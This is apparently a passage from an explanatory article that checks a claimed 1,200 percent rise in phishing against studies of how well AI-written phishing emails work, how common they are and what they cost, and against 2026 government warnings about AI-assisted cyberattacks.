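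These click rates are rough because each group had only about 25 people. A formatting fault changed the links in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, those emails had a higher click rate, at 72 percent, than the other 13, which got about five clicks, or 38 percent. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email. The equal scores therefore don't show that AI writes as well as an expert who has done the same research.

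*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with about 7,700 people at a university. The table compares the click rates in the three experiments.

| Who wrote the email | 112 participants | 101 participants | 7,700 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, one message for a whole group | 37% | – | 3.7% |
| AI, tailored to each recipient | – | 54% | 10.0% |
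| AI, with human corrections | 62% | 56% | – |
| People, ordinary spam or phishing | – | 12% | 4.1% |
| People, expert or tailored message | 74% | 54% | 24.2% |

The university test has lower rates partly because the staff had just been trained to spot phishing and told to delete anything suspicious. The 101 participants in the earlier experiment had signed up for what they thought were marketing emails. The university test is more realistic in this respect, although its emails bypassed the spam filter. Bypassing it may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tried it.

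At the university, AI gave no advantage when everyone received the same message, but using it to tailor messages raised the click rate to 10 percent. People who tailored emails by hand got more than twice that rate, but they needed almost 12 hours to write only 100 emails.

AI's main attraction for criminals is its low cost. In the 101-person experiment, a tailored email cost about four cents in AI fees. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, or almost $20 at the average US wage. Czybik and colleagues used smaller models on their own hardware and put the cost at three cents.

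Heiding and colleagues calculated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. This estimate is less certain than the click rates, because nobody has a credible figure for how many clicks lead to stolen money. The researchers instead used rates from legitimate online marketing, between 0.6 and 7.9 percent, and left out the time a criminal needs to turn a click into money. They estimated that building the tool would cost about $16,000. At a middling rate of 2.35 percent, a criminal would have to target almost 10,000 people to break even.

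These results give criminals a strong reason to send more phishing, but they don't show how much more they sent. In an article dated 30 May 2024, Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath forecast that phishing would increase drastically "over the coming years". The next day, Hinton told his audience in Geneva that it had already gone up 1,200 percent the year before.

### How much phishing criminals write with AI

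The best evidence on real attacks comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the security company Barracuda. They estimated that AI wrote at least 14 percent of business email compromise messages in April 2025, up from 7.6 percent a year earlier. They estimated the share for ordinary spam in April 2025 at 51 percent. Reports of the study often call the business email compromise messages "targeted email attacks".

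Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) is based on hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the company detected between February 2022 and April 2025. To measure how often detectors wrongly labelled emails as AI-written, the researchers assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Any earlier email that a detector flagged therefore counted as a false alarm. They tried three detectors, all of which found a steady increase in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release, and took their main estimates from the most precise one. A detector that rarely raises false alarms tends to miss some AI text, which is why the estimates are worded as "at least".

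Neither percentage is a share of all phishing. Spam includes plain advertising, and business email compromise is only one kind of fraud. If SlashNext is the source of Hinton's number, the percentage for business email compromise is the better guide to it, because that category made up about two thirds of the phishing in SlashNext's 2023 report.

Criminals seem to have used AI mostly to improve messages they would have sent anyway. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but were no more urgent than those written by people. Some were reworded copies of one message, which may help them get past filters. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, says in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mainly use AI to improve quality "rather than altering attack strategies".

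Newer data come from Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing and counts the attacks that get past email filters and that users report. It has about four million users in 125 countries, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026). AI wrote between 1 and 4 percent of these attacks for several years and less than 5 percent in most of 2025, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI-Generated Phishing Attacks Surged by 14X*. In December 2025 the share rose to 56 percent, and the trend continued into 2026.

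The "14X" in that headline could easily mislead readers in the same way as the 12,200 percent claim. AI's share of phishing messages rose by a factor of 14, from 4 to 56 percent. If people had kept writing the same number of messages themselves, the total would have slightly more than doubled. If criminals had switched from writing messages themselves to using AI, the total wouldn't have grown at all.

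The security training company KnowBe4 found "some use of AI" in 82.6 percent of phishing emails between September 2024 and February 2025, according to MediaPost's *Phishing For AI*. That is about twenty times Hoxhunt's share for the same winter. "Some use" could include messages that a person wrote and AI only corrected or varied, which may explain part of the gap. Both companies sell training against phishing, so neither is a disinterested source.

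### How much AI can have added

AI's share of phishing limits how much AI can have increased the total. If criminals send 1,000 messages, AI writes 76 of them, and criminals would have sent the other 924 anyway, then AI has increased the total by at most 76/924, or about 8 percent.

If AI writes a share *s* of all messages and criminals would have sent the rest anyway, AI can have multiplied the total by at most 1/(1 − *s*). The effect is that large only if criminals would have sent none of the AI-written messages without AI, and AI did not increase the total at all if they would have written every one of those messages by hand.

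| Messages | AI's share | Largest factor AI can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise, April 2024 | 7.6% | 1.08 |
| Business email compromise, April 2025 | 14% | 1.16 |
| Spam, April 2025 | 51% | 2.04 |
| Reported phishing that passed filters, December 2025 | 56% | 2.27 |
| Phishing with "some use of AI", winter 2024–25 | 82.6% | 5.75 |
| *Needed for "a factor of 12"* | *91.7%* | *12* |
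| *Needed for a 12,200% increase* | *99.2%* | *123* |

None of the measured shares of AI-written messages is high enough to explain a twelvefold rise. If AI wrote 7.6 percent of the messages, people would still have had to write about eleven times as many by hand as the year before, and large language models can't account for that. If Hinton's number comes from SlashNext, AI probably explains even less of the rise, because SlashNext's data end in September 2023, when AI's share of business email compromise was presumably below 7.6 percent.

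KnowBe4's figure comes closest, but it too covers a later period. MediaPost reports that the figure was 53.5 percent higher than a year earlier. If that means the share of phishing emails involving AI grew by 53.5 percent, the share was about 54 percent in the winter of 2023–24, enough to explain a 2.2-fold rise.

The same calculation can check other claims about AI and phishing. Abnormal AI (2025), a security company, reports that business email compromise grew by more than 50 percent between 2023 and 2024. At a share of 7.6 percent, AI-written messages could explain only a small part of that growth. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* reports that Cofense, another security company, caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024, and attributed much of the increase to AI. AI-written messages would have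 had to make up about 55 percent of the 2025 total to explain the whole increase, but Hoxhunt found a share of less than 5 percent for most of that year.

The share of messages written by AI can grow without the total number growing. APWG counted 1.07 million phishing sites in the last quarter of 2023 and slightly fewer in the same quarter of 2024, while AI's share was rising.

The limit depends on good detection. Criminals can edit AI text until a detector no longer recognises it, so the true share in April 2024 was probably above 7.6 percent. But for it to have been 92 percent, the detector would have had to miss eleven of every twelve AI-written messages. That seems unlikely, because the researchers had tested their detectors on emails they had generated with AI.

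A more serious problem is the assumption that criminals would have sent all the other messages anyway. AI can help with an attack without writing the email. *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape* (O'Neill and Heiding, 2025) describes how language models can find targets, collect information about them, and help attackers who work in a foreign language. It also mentions faked voices and video. A gang might use AI to compile a list of 10,000 victims and send them all an old email that a person wrote. Those messages would count as human-written, even though the gang might not have sent them without AI.

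The calculation therefore limits only how much AI-written text can have added, and AI's total effect may be larger if it helped attackers in other ways. To account for a twelvefold rise, that help would have to have caused most of the phishing that people wrote themselves. None of these studies measured it, but an effect that large is unlikely because the other counts for 2023 and 2024 show no twelvefold rise.

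### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026

AI-assisted attacks clearly increased in the autumn of 2026, more than a year after the podcast. On 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers were fixing security flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that even then experts had not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being found.

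Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), is about "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks largely by themselves. Security teams developed such tools to test their own defences. Attackers now combine them with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC added that none of the exploited weaknesses were "new or novel".

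In a similar warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI said that attackers had used AI against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. One framework, Artex, automates several stages of an attack, from finding weak points to stealing data. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order by President Trump, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Skinner also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

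These warnings support Hinton's general worry that people will use AI for cyberattacks. They give less support to his fear that AI will invent new kinds of attack, since the NCSC describes familiar weaknesses that attackers now exploit faster and at lower cost.

The NCSC and FBI statements can't confirm Hinton's figure, because "a marked rise" and "numerous" don't give a percentage, and a rise that began in September 2026 isn't evidence about 2024. They also mainly describe software that breaks into computer systems, while Hinton was talking about phishing.
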